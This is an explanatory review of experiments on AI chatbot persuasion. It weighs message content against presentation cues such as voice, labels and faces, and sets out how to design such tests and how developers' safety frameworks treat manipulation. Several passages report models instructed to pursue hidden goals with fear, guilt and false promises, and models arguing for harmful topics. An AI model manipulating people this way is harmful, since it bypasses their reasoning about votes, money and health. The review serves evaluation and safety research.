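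*Density* is a slightly misleading name because the measure counts claims per conversation rather than per word. The restricted AI wrote about 350 words per conversation and the unrestricted one about 1,900. The restricted AI made more claims per hundred words (3.4 against 1.9) but persuaded people less.

Removing facts also seems to reduce persuasion. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that chatbots told not to use facts were far less persuasive in election experiments. Chen and colleagues caution that this instruction may make a model worse at conversation in general, which would make facts look more important than they are.

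The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. At 0.30 percentage points per claim, the slower AI should have lost 7.5 points when it made 25 fewer claims, but it lost only 4.2. Diminishing returns could account for that, since later claims probably add less than earlier ones. The tie between the restricted AI and the coached debaters is harder to explain. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, a 54% increase, which implies that they made fewer than five. The restricted AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive.

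The debaters may have picked better claims or explained them more clearly. They may also have benefited from writing in a more human way, which would be a presentation effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, humans were 1.4 percentage points more persuasive than AI. This difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07) and disappeared when they left out the restricted AI.

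The two-route model suggests that claims may also work partly as a cue, if people take a long list of them as a sign of a strong case. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. This could happen because people were impressed by quantity, or because they weighed every claim carefully but didn't know which were false.

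The strongest evidence against the importance of claim density comes from Chen and colleagues, who gave their chatbots the same instruction to use facts. Averaged over all models, the instruction made no clear difference. It increased the support Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained for its position from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points, but reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 points. The older GPT-4.1 had also done worse with the instruction.

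Chen and colleagues also had a language model rate the strategies in 4,790 conversations. Citing sources and numbers was unrelated to changes of opinion, but suggestions to act, such as by calling a representative, were associated with large changes. A chatbot is more likely to suggest action to someone who already seems convinced, so the suggestions may be a result of persuasion rather than a cause.

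These results weaken the claim that more facts always persuade more. They are still strong evidence that what a chatbot writes matters, because an instruction halved the chatbot's effect without changing its name, label or chat window. This evidence doesn't fully separate content from tone, since a chatbot that concentrates on statistics may also sound colder.

### From opinions to donations and signatures

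In the last of their four experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, some participants chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve. Others chatted with one of 18 professional canvassers, and a control group had a conversation about something else.

The AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21p per person, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 percentage points. Compared with the canvassers, the AI increased the share of givers by 6.0 percentage points and the average gift by about 13p. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect about four and a half months later, when the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice.

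The result is impressive, but it doesn't show that content matters more than presentation. The experiment made canvassers, who normally talk to people, type instead. That took away their voices, their smiles and the awkwardness of refusing someone face to face, none of which the AI had to begin with. Participants also found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, so its manner, as well as its facts, may have helped persuade them.

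The stakes were also low. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that gifts of less than a pound may be weak evidence about ordinary donations. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is a much easier decision than giving about £36.50, the average per donor when the canvassers' firm previously raised £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 donors.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of compliance. A chatbot asked participants to use their own name and email address to sign a real petition on a subject such as child poverty or the treatment of pigs. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment (8,000 people) and by 19.7 points in the second (9,950 people).

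The chatbot versions that changed opinions the most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across 8 in the second. With so few versions, both correlations are very imprecise. The second could be anywhere from about -0.6 to 0.8, so a strong link can't be ruled out.

A direct comparison of strategies is more informative. Facts about the issue were among the best ways to change opinions in the second experiment but the worst way to collect signatures:

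| Strategy | Increase in the share who signed |
|---|---|
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 pp |
| Gradually firmer commitments, much like the foot-in-the-door technique | 20.6 pp |
| A concrete plan for when and how to act | 21.2 pp |
| Free choice among all the strategies | 23.7 pp |

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the two outcomes involve different people. Opinions changed mostly among those who hadn't supported the petition, while most of the additional signatures came from those who had. Someone who already wants better treatment for pigs doesn't need another statistic about them, but may need encouragement to sign. The facts in the donation experiment were more useful for prompting action because they described what a gift would do rather than why the problem was serious.

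A presentation cue might have its best chance of working here. A pair of eyes doesn't give anyone a reason to change their mind about pigs, but it might make a supporter uncomfortable about closing the window without signing. This is a guess, because none of the versions had eyes. If it's right, a cue could fail to change opinions in every experiment and still affect compliance.

### A fairer comparison

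It is tempting to compare the AI's 14 pp with the 1 pp that separated AI and human labels in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, and to conclude that content matters 14 times as much as presentation. But the 14 pp is the difference between hearing an argument and hearing none, while the label experiment compared two presentations of one argument. A designer who is considering a new voice or label already has something to say. The alternative is to improve the message, so the effect of the cue should be compared with the effect of that improvement:

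| Change | Kind of change | Difference in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use facts, 2025 | Content | +2.29 pp |
| Arguments tailored to the individual | Content | +0.43 pp |
| Conversation instead of a written message | Format and content | +2.94 and +3.60 pp |
| Short, slow replies instead of long, instant ones | Content and timing | -4.2 pp |
| AI label instead of a human label on the same text | Presentation | -1.04 pp, not significant |

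Content still has a larger effect than presentation, but by a much smaller margin. Many people fear the tailoring of arguments to a person's views and background, but this change of content added less than half a point. The label's effect is uncertain and could be anywhere from zero to as large as the benefit of the instruction to use facts. In the 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, presenting the chatbot as a human made no difference. Political videos have only a small advantage over text, which also suggests that presentation has little effect.

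The largest effects in these experiments come from changes to the message. But researchers have tested dozens of models, instructions and strategies on tens of thousands of people, and only a handful of presentation cues on samples of that size. They were therefore more likely to find a powerful way of arguing than a powerful way of looking or sounding, even if both existed. The evidence supports the conclusion that, in written messages, changing the label or the apparent identity of the author matters less than changing how much information they contain. It doesn't support extending that conclusion to gaze or to a robot's physical presence.

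### People who had already agreed to listen

Researchers paid all of these participants, so presentation cues played no part in attracting them. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for an average of seven. They evidently didn't mind the conversation, but they had also signed up for a survey and set aside the time.

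The slowed-down AI provides a little evidence on whether presentation keeps people talking. It took a minute and a half to send each reply, yet participants stayed for 6.4 exchanges, compared with 6.5 for the fast version. But unpaid people with other things to do might have left after the first wait.

Ben Tappin argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) that a message's effect on a population depends on both how many people see it and how much it persuades each of them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise considers getting people's attention harder than being persuasive.

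In an invented example, a campaign invites 10,000 people to chat with a chatbot. With a plain invitation, 200 accept, and the chatbot moves them by an average of 12 points, or 2,400 points in total. With a friendly face on the invitation, 300 accept, and the total rises to 3,600 if the extra 100 are as easy to persuade as the others. An experiment that began after people had accepted would show no effect from the face.

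To get the same total from the original 200 people, the campaign would have to move each of them by 18 points. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that even the most persuasive combination of the models, instructions and training methods they had tested would move people by 15.9 points. A modest cue at the start could therefore increase the total more than the best arguments available in 2025. The face could also put people off. If only 150 accepted, the campaign would lose a quarter of its effect, even with the chatbot's words unchanged.

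Getting people's attention also costs money. Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter would cost between $48 and $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 with ordinary campaign methods. They also thought ordinary methods were much easier to use on a large scale. A voice or face that got more people to start a conversation could lower the cost of persuading each voter, even if it did not itself change anyone's opinion.

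The evidence on labels has the same gap, because on a real website some people may see "written by AI" and read no further.

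## How can a persuasion test hold content fixed and vary only presentation?

In a *content-fixed comparison*, every group in the experiment gets the same content and only the presentation differs. This is easy to arrange for a poster but hard for a conversation, because a machine that responds to people won't tell them all the same things. Researchers can choose among three levels of control, and stricter control makes the experiment less like a real conversation.

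### Scripts, recorded replies and shared prompts

The strictest level is an *identical script*. Researchers write one text and present it to everybody, for example on a screen to half the participants and through a loudspeaker to the rest. The experiments that put different labels on one policy message used this method, as did the experiment with the scripted robot head. Apart from chance, only the presentation can explain a difference between the groups. But participants can't reply, so the result applies more to announcements and advertisements than to chatbots.

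With *identical recorded replies*, participants can talk to the machine, but everyone gets the same prepared replies in the same order, whatever they say. The replies must therefore be vague enough to fit almost anything, and a participant who asks what a hospital bed costs will notice that the reply doesn't answer the question. Researchers can make the conversation more natural by preparing more replies and having software pick the most suitable one, but people who react differently to a voice will then also hear different replies.

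The loosest level is an *identical model and prompt*. Every group talks to the same language model with the same instructions, and only the voice, face or name differs. The conversations are natural, but no two participants get the same words. The phone experiment with male and female voices worked this way. *The Sound of Persuasion* describes it as "holding constant rhetorical strategy", but only the model and instructions were constant. If people interrupted the female voice more often, for example, the AI would have spent more of those calls dealing with interruptions.

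Researchers can also let the wording vary and check afterwards whether the arguments stayed the same. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment by Lisa Argyle's team at Brigham Young University, in which a language model argued against people's views on immigration or schools. Some participants read a generic paragraph, and others read one tailored to their background. The rest debated with the model for six turns or had a "motivational interview", a technique from therapy in which questions help people talk themselves into a change. The team used machine learning to map the core arguments and found they were the same in every format.

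This check is useful, but it can miss differences in content. In a debate, a speaker can repeat an argument three times, answer an objection to it and add an example without introducing a new core argument.

### When a cue changes the conversation

Suppose a children's hospital adds a warm voice to its fundraising chatbot, and people who hear it ask more questions, learn more about the hospital and give more. The total effect of the voice is the whole increase in donations, while the direct effect is the part that would remain if people with and without the voice had received the same words.

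The hospital needs the total effect to decide whether to pay for the voice. Researchers measure it by randomly assigning people to voice or text, letting the conversations run, and comparing everyone in the two groups. The direct effect helps explain why the voice works. If the direct effect is zero, a text chatbot that encourages questions might raise just as much money, and banning human-sounding voices would do little to stop a persuasive machine.

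Comparing only conversations of the same length can give the wrong estimate of the direct effect. Suppose that 100 people type and 100 people talk, and that the voice has no direct effect on their opinions. In each group, 40 people are keen on the hospital, have a long conversation and move 10 points towards supporting it. The voice also draws 30 lukewarm people into long conversations, and they move 4 points. The average shift in long conversations is then 10 points for text and about 7.4 for voice. The voice seems to make people less persuaded, although it increased support by keeping lukewarm people talking. Statistical adjustment for the length of the conversation or the number of arguments can cause the same error.

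A safer method is to replay conversations. Researchers record typed and spoken conversations, then present both sets to new participants, as text to some and as speech to others. If a conversation changes people's views more when they hear it than when they read it, the difference is the direct effect of voice. If the spoken conversations are more persuasive than the typed ones even when both are read, voice also had an indirect effect, by changing what was said. The drawback is that the new participants can't raise their own objections.

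Another option is to have every participant hold the same kind of typed chat with the model, which writes a closing appeal at the end. After the appeal is written, each participant is randomly assigned to read it or hear it, so the voice can't have influenced what it says. However, this measures the direct effect of one spoken message, which may be much smaller than the effect of a voice that talks for ten minutes.

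### Building the experiment

The hospital might first test whether people give more when they hear an appeal than when they read it. Voices differ in pitch, speed and accent, so the hospital should use a dozen or more and assign them at random.

Researchers should generate the appeal once, check its facts, and then use the same text for both groups, displaying it to one and having speech software read it to the other. The text needs to suit both forms, because a listener can't see headings or click on links. The match still isn't perfect, because a speaker has to stress some words more than others, and stressing "children" rather than "hospital" slightly changes the message.

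A test also needs to match length, speed and delay, and instructions alone may not be enough. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted an AI to the speed and message length of human debaters, they found that some models kept writing too much and others too little. They solved this by resetting each model's length target every day. For example, if the target average is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of the sample, its remaining messages must average (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. The software drew the delays at random.

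The match still wasn't exact, because the AI's targets came from messages the debaters wrote before they were coached. The AI averaged 55 words per message and 92 seconds per reply, while the coached debaters averaged 59 words and 110 seconds. The AI's conversations also lasted longer (6.4 exchanges against 4.7), so it wrote about 350 words per conversation and the debaters about 280. Matching message length therefore doesn't ensure that the total amount of content is similar.

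The researchers could reveal the text at speaking speed to match the pace of a voice, but few people read like that outside an experiment. A second text group that reads at its own pace would show whether the pacing itself makes a difference. Other controls can distort an experiment too. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human debaters' messages, but they acknowledge that this may have slowed the debaters down.

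The experiment also needs a control group that nobody tries to persuade. In a chatbot study, this group can chat with an AI about an unrelated topic, as in Hackenburg's experiments. This is a better control than an unrelated video, which would make the groups differ in format as well as persuasion.

The researchers should ask participants what they noticed about the presentation only after they have decided whether to give, because asking earlier would draw attention to the voice. They should report how many participants noticed the voice but keep everyone in the main analysis.

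The main outcome should be a real gift, with opinions about the hospital as a second outcome. Researchers need to be careful that a change in opinion doesn't by itself change the measure of giving. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, offered people a petition that matched their final opinion, then counted signatures only if the petition also matched the AI's goal. A successful argument could therefore increase the number of signatures by changing which petition people saw, even if nobody became more willing to sign. To measure willingness separately, the researchers could have offered everybody the same petition.

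People who leave early can make a cue look more persuasive than it is. Suppose 1,000 people read the appeal and their opinions move an average of 7.2 points, while another 1,000 hear it from a talking face. The face drives away the 100 people who would not have moved, and the other 900 move an average of 8 points. Comparing only those who stayed with the readers would make the face appear to add 0.8 points, although it made the appeal no more persuasive. For donations, researchers can simply count those who leave as giving nothing. Opinions are harder because nobody knows what the people who left thought.

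Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 3.5% and 5% of participants, and in two of their four experiments the losses differed between groups. They calculated *Lee bounds* to see how much this could change the results. This method removes the extra people from the group that lost fewer, once by taking out those with the most favourable results and once by taking out those with the least favourable. The AI kept its lead over the humans in both cases. An effect of 1 or 2 points from a presentation cue might not survive such a test, which is a reason to keep the experiment short enough that few people leave.

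A survey several months later can show whether the persuasive effect lasts, but it may not show whether the difference between voice and text lasts. If voice adds 2 points at first and that gain fades as quickly as the AI's effect did in Hackenburg's follow-up, only about 0.3 points will remain, too little to detect in an ordinary experiment. A follow-up after a week or two would be more useful.

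Finally, participants deserve to know what the researchers did. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, written instructions and a compulsory quiz to tell participants that the charities, investment funds and food supplements in their experiment were invented. Debriefing can interfere with a follow-up, because people who learn that a speaker misled them may change their minds again. The hospital can largely avoid this problem by making only true claims and not pretending its voice is human.

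### What four groups can show

The experiment becomes much more informative if the hospital tests two appeals instead of one. A short appeal might simply ask for help, while a longer one adds facts about what the money buys. Half of the people who get each appeal read it and half hear it. In an invented example, support for the hospital rises by these amounts compared with the control group:

| Appeal | Text | Voice | Gain from voice |
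|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 points | 5 points | 1 point |
| With facts | 8 points | 11 points | 3 points |
| Gain from facts | 4 points | 6 points | |

The content effect is the average gain from the facts, which is (4 + 6) / 2 = 5 points. The presentation effect is the average gain from the voice, (1 + 3) / 2 = 2 points. The *interaction* is the difference between the two gains from the voice, 3 − 1 = 2 points. The voice helps the factual appeal more than the short one, perhaps because it keeps people's attention on the facts.

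Researchers would have concluded that the voice adds 1 point if they had tested only the short appeal, or 3 points if they had tested only the factual one. The voice could instead add 3 points to the short appeal and 1 to the factual one. It would then look more like a substitute for arguments, as the two-route model predicts for people who don't think hard about a message.

These numbers don't show that content matters two and a half times as much as presentation, because the hospital could have enlarged the content effect by writing a worse short appeal. The comparison is useful only if the hospital would seriously consider each appeal.

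The control group cancels out of all three effects, because each is one group's result minus another's. But it is still needed to tell whether the short written appeal persuaded people or put them off.

### How many people an experiment needs

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a true difference (80% *power*) and accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. Comparing two averages takes about 15.7 × (standard deviation / difference)² people per group. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and 0.84 to the 80%.

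Suppose opinions on a 0-to-100 scale have a *residual* standard deviation of 20 points, meaning the spread left after the analysis adjusts for people's first answers.

| Outcome | Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | 2 pp | about 1,570 |
| Opinion | 1 pp | about 6,280 |
| Share of givers | 53% against 50% | about 4,350 |
| Gift out of a £1 bonus | 2p | about 6,280 |

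Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people. The third row uses a similar formula for shares. The last row assumes a standard deviation of 40p, roughly what the margin of error in Hackenburg's donation experiment implies. Gifts vary this much because many people give nothing and others give the whole pound.

If the standard deviation without people's first answers were 30 points, detecting a 2-point difference would take about 3,530 people per group.

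With the four-group design, detecting an average gain of 2 points from the voice takes only about 785 people per group, because both text groups count towards text and both voice groups towards voice. Detecting an interaction of 2 points takes about 3,140 people per group, or 12,560 in all, not counting the control group. A smaller experiment can still estimate the interaction, but failing to find one would be weak evidence that there is none.

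### When people's results are not independent

These numbers are valid only if one person's result carries no information about another's. That isn't true when everyone in the same week sees the same picture, as in the museum study of donation signs. A school holiday or a cold spell may make all of that week's visitors slightly more or less generous, whatever the picture shows.

The usual correction divides the number of people by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of people per week and r is the correlation between their results. With 34,100 visitors over 28 weeks, m is about 1,218. If we assume, for illustration, a tiny r of 0.005, the divisor is about 7.1. The 34,100 visitors are equivalent to about 4,800 independent people, or 1,200 for each of the four signs.

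More visitors would barely help. With 28 weeks and this correlation, even millions of visitors would give no more information than 28 / 0.005 = 5,600 independent people. Changing the sign more often would help much more. If the museum changed it every day in a random order, there would be 196 days with about 174 visitors each. If the correlation within days were the same, the same visitors would give as much information as about 18,300 independent people, nearly four times as many as with weekly changes.

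The same problem can arise with voices. In the phone experiment, about 4,300 people heard one of 14 voices, or roughly 307 per voice. Suppose the correlation between the responses of people who heard the same voice was also 0.005, because some speakers were more pleasant than others of the same gender. The calls would then provide as much information as about 1,700 independent calls, and the smallest difference between male and female voices that the experiment could reliably detect would rise from about 0.09 to 0.14 standard deviations. Adding voices would help more than making more calls with the same ones.

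### Showing that a cue makes no difference

A finding of no significant difference may only mean that the experiment was too small. Argyle's team found that neither tailored messages nor conversations were more persuasive than a generic paragraph; all of them moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points. But if the nearly 3,700 participants were evenly divided over two studies with five groups each, there were about 370 in each group. With a standard deviation of 20 points, even the two studies combined could reliably detect only differences of about 2.9 points or more, so a conversation would have had to be about twice as persuasive as the generic paragraph.

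An *equivalence test* addresses this problem by reversing the burden of proof. Before collecting data, researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider too small to matter. They then run two tests, one for whether the difference is above the margin's lower limit and one for whether it is below the upper limit. In practice, they calculate a 90% confidence interval and check whether all of it lies within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% chance of error on one side.

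Hackenburg, for example, found a tie between the restricted AI and the coached debaters, with a 95% confidence interval of -1.7 to 1.6 points for the difference. The corresponding 90% interval is about -1.4 to 1.3, so the two were equivalent within a margin of 2 points, but the experiment can't establish equivalence within 1 point. For the label experiment on policy messages, the same calculation gives an interval of about -2.6 to 0.5 points for the difference between an AI label and a human label. That interval extends beyond the 2-point margin, so the experiment doesn't establish that the choice between those labels is unimportant.

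Researchers have to choose the margin in advance because almost any result can pass if the margin is wide enough. A margin of 2 points may be reasonable for a message that moves opinions by 15 points, but it is far too wide for one that moves them by 3. The hospital could base its margin on costs. If the voice has to bring in an extra 1p per person to cover its cost, a difference of less than 1p is too small to matter.

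Equivalence tests need slightly more people than ordinary ones. If a cue truly has no effect and the standard deviation is 20 points, researchers need about 1,710 people per group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 2 points, and about 6,850 per group to show it within 1 point.

### A comparison in which everything differs

In the 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, content and presentation changed together. In the first of its two experiments, with 12,988 participants, the campaign video and the AI chats about college fees differed in at least five ways:

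| | Campaign video | AI chat |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | A human | One of four language models |
| Format | Film with sound | Text |
| Length | 30 to 60 seconds | Median of seven turns |
| Words from the persuader | Perhaps 150 at most | Median of 614 |
| Words from the participant | None | Median of 68 |

The AI did better, but any of the differences listed in the table could explain the result. To measure the effect of the video format, researchers would need to present both the advertisement's script and an AI's message as text and as film, with a separate group for each of the four versions and the same speaker in both films.

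The comparison on the other issue, the minimum wage, has a further weakness. A technical fault made the campaign video appear as a blank page, so Chen and colleagues used the result of an earlier experiment, in which the video had changed the share of people opposed to a higher minimum wage by 9.7 pp. After reweighting the earlier participants to resemble the new ones, they estimated the video's effect at 5.9 pp, compared with an average of 13.6 pp for the AI. The reweighting nearly doubled the AI's lead, from 3.9 to 7.7 pp, even though the average differences between the two samples were small. The AI was ahead either way, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

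The benchmark is better at comparing content because all the chatbots used the same chat window, and the researchers randomly assigned the model and its instructions. In the second experiment, with 6,157 people, they dropped the video and had the chatbots argue against whatever each participant believed. Differences between the chatbots must therefore have come mainly from what they wrote, though their speed and writing style may also have differed.

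### What current evaluations vary

AI developers have reason to test persuasion, because a model that can change people's beliefs could help swing an election or sell a useless medicine. Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They studied *manipulation*, which they define as influence that bypasses or weakens people's ability to reason.

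In a study by Akbulut and colleagues, participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third chatted with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another third chatted with a model that had the same goal but was not instructed to use those tactics and was told not to deceive anyone. The rest turned over cards with one-sided arguments. Appeals to fear or guilt and false promises are content because they are part of what the model tells people, although the researchers call the tactics "manipulative cues".

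In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one such tactic when it was told to manipulate, and 8.8% when it wasn't. Yet people's opinions and actions often changed about equally in both groups. Because both groups used the same chat window, the comparison isolates content fairly well, although a model that tries to frighten people may also write in a different tone.

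The comparison with the cards is less controlled, because a conversation differs from a set of cards in format, length and the chance to ask questions. The cards' supposed source also varied by topic: summaries of search results for policies, analysts' views for investments, and a focus group's opinions for supplements. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the AI may have looked least effective on supplements partly because the supplement cards were unusually persuasive. The supposed source of a message is a presentation cue, so a cue that nobody meant to test may have affected the comparison between topics. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, mentions the weak result on health but not this explanation.

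Google DeepMind could turn the experiment into a test of presentation by comparing text with voice instead of comparing two sets of instructions. If the three subjects attracted equal numbers, each had about 1,120 people per group, enough to reliably detect a rise in signatures or purchases from 50% to about 56%. Voice and video have had much smaller effects in large experiments, so the new test would need more people. The results also differed between India and the other two countries, so voice might make a difference in India even if it makes none in Britain.

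Akbulut and colleagues tested only text and suggest studying audio and video later. King writes that the company will next examine audio, video and images. Hackenburg and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, list spoken and face-to-face conversation first among their ideas for future work. The team's large 2025 study also used text, and varied models, instructions, training and tailoring.

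Some persuasion evaluations have no human audience. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports how often models try to persuade when someone asks them to argue for conspiracy theories or harmful acts. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 hardly ever tried to persuade on plainly harmful topics. The evaluation is useful for testing whether a model will refuse, but it can't show whether a voice would make a willing model's arguments more persuasive.

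| Evaluation | What it varied | How people met the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | Instructions, subject, country | Text chat |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Persuader, subject, speed and length | Text chat |
| Chen and colleagues | Model, instructions, issue | Text chat |
| FAR.AI | Model and topic | No measured effect on people |

None of these evaluations compared the same AI message with and without a voice or face. Text is a sensible place to start because text tests are cheap to run and let researchers compare many models quickly. But many people now talk to AI aloud, and text-only results could underestimate or overestimate the risk.

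The companies' safety frameworks don't fill this gap. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a warning level for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, if this would probably cause additional severe harm. The company calls this level exploratory and measures the added harm against a world without generative AI, so a set of cards is a reasonable control for its purposes but a poor one for studying presentation.

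The framework applies to models, but a voice or face may be part of the product built around a model. Google DeepMind lists modality as a factor in deciding whether a new version needs another assessment. But if a developer adds an animated face to a model that passed its tests in text, the model hasn't changed, and it is unclear whether the face would lead to a new test.

In 2024, OpenAI tested how well GPT-4o's voice persuades people, but it has since changed its approach. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focused on three other kinds of capability. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company explained that it would deal with persuasion through rules for its models, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

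OpenAI has since covered harmful manipulation again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that explains how the company meets its obligations under Californian and European law. The framework defines the risk mainly as influence operations and election interference. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and sets no capability levels for manipulation, although it does for cyberattacks and biological weapons. It argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before release.

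Monitoring is much less useful for measuring the effect of a voice than for detecting influence operations, where a company can look for groups of accounts that spread the same propaganda. People choose whether to talk or type, and those who talk may be lonelier, older or more trusting to begin with. To learn what the voice itself does, OpenAI would have to assign it at random to users who had agreed to take part, then measure what they believed or did.
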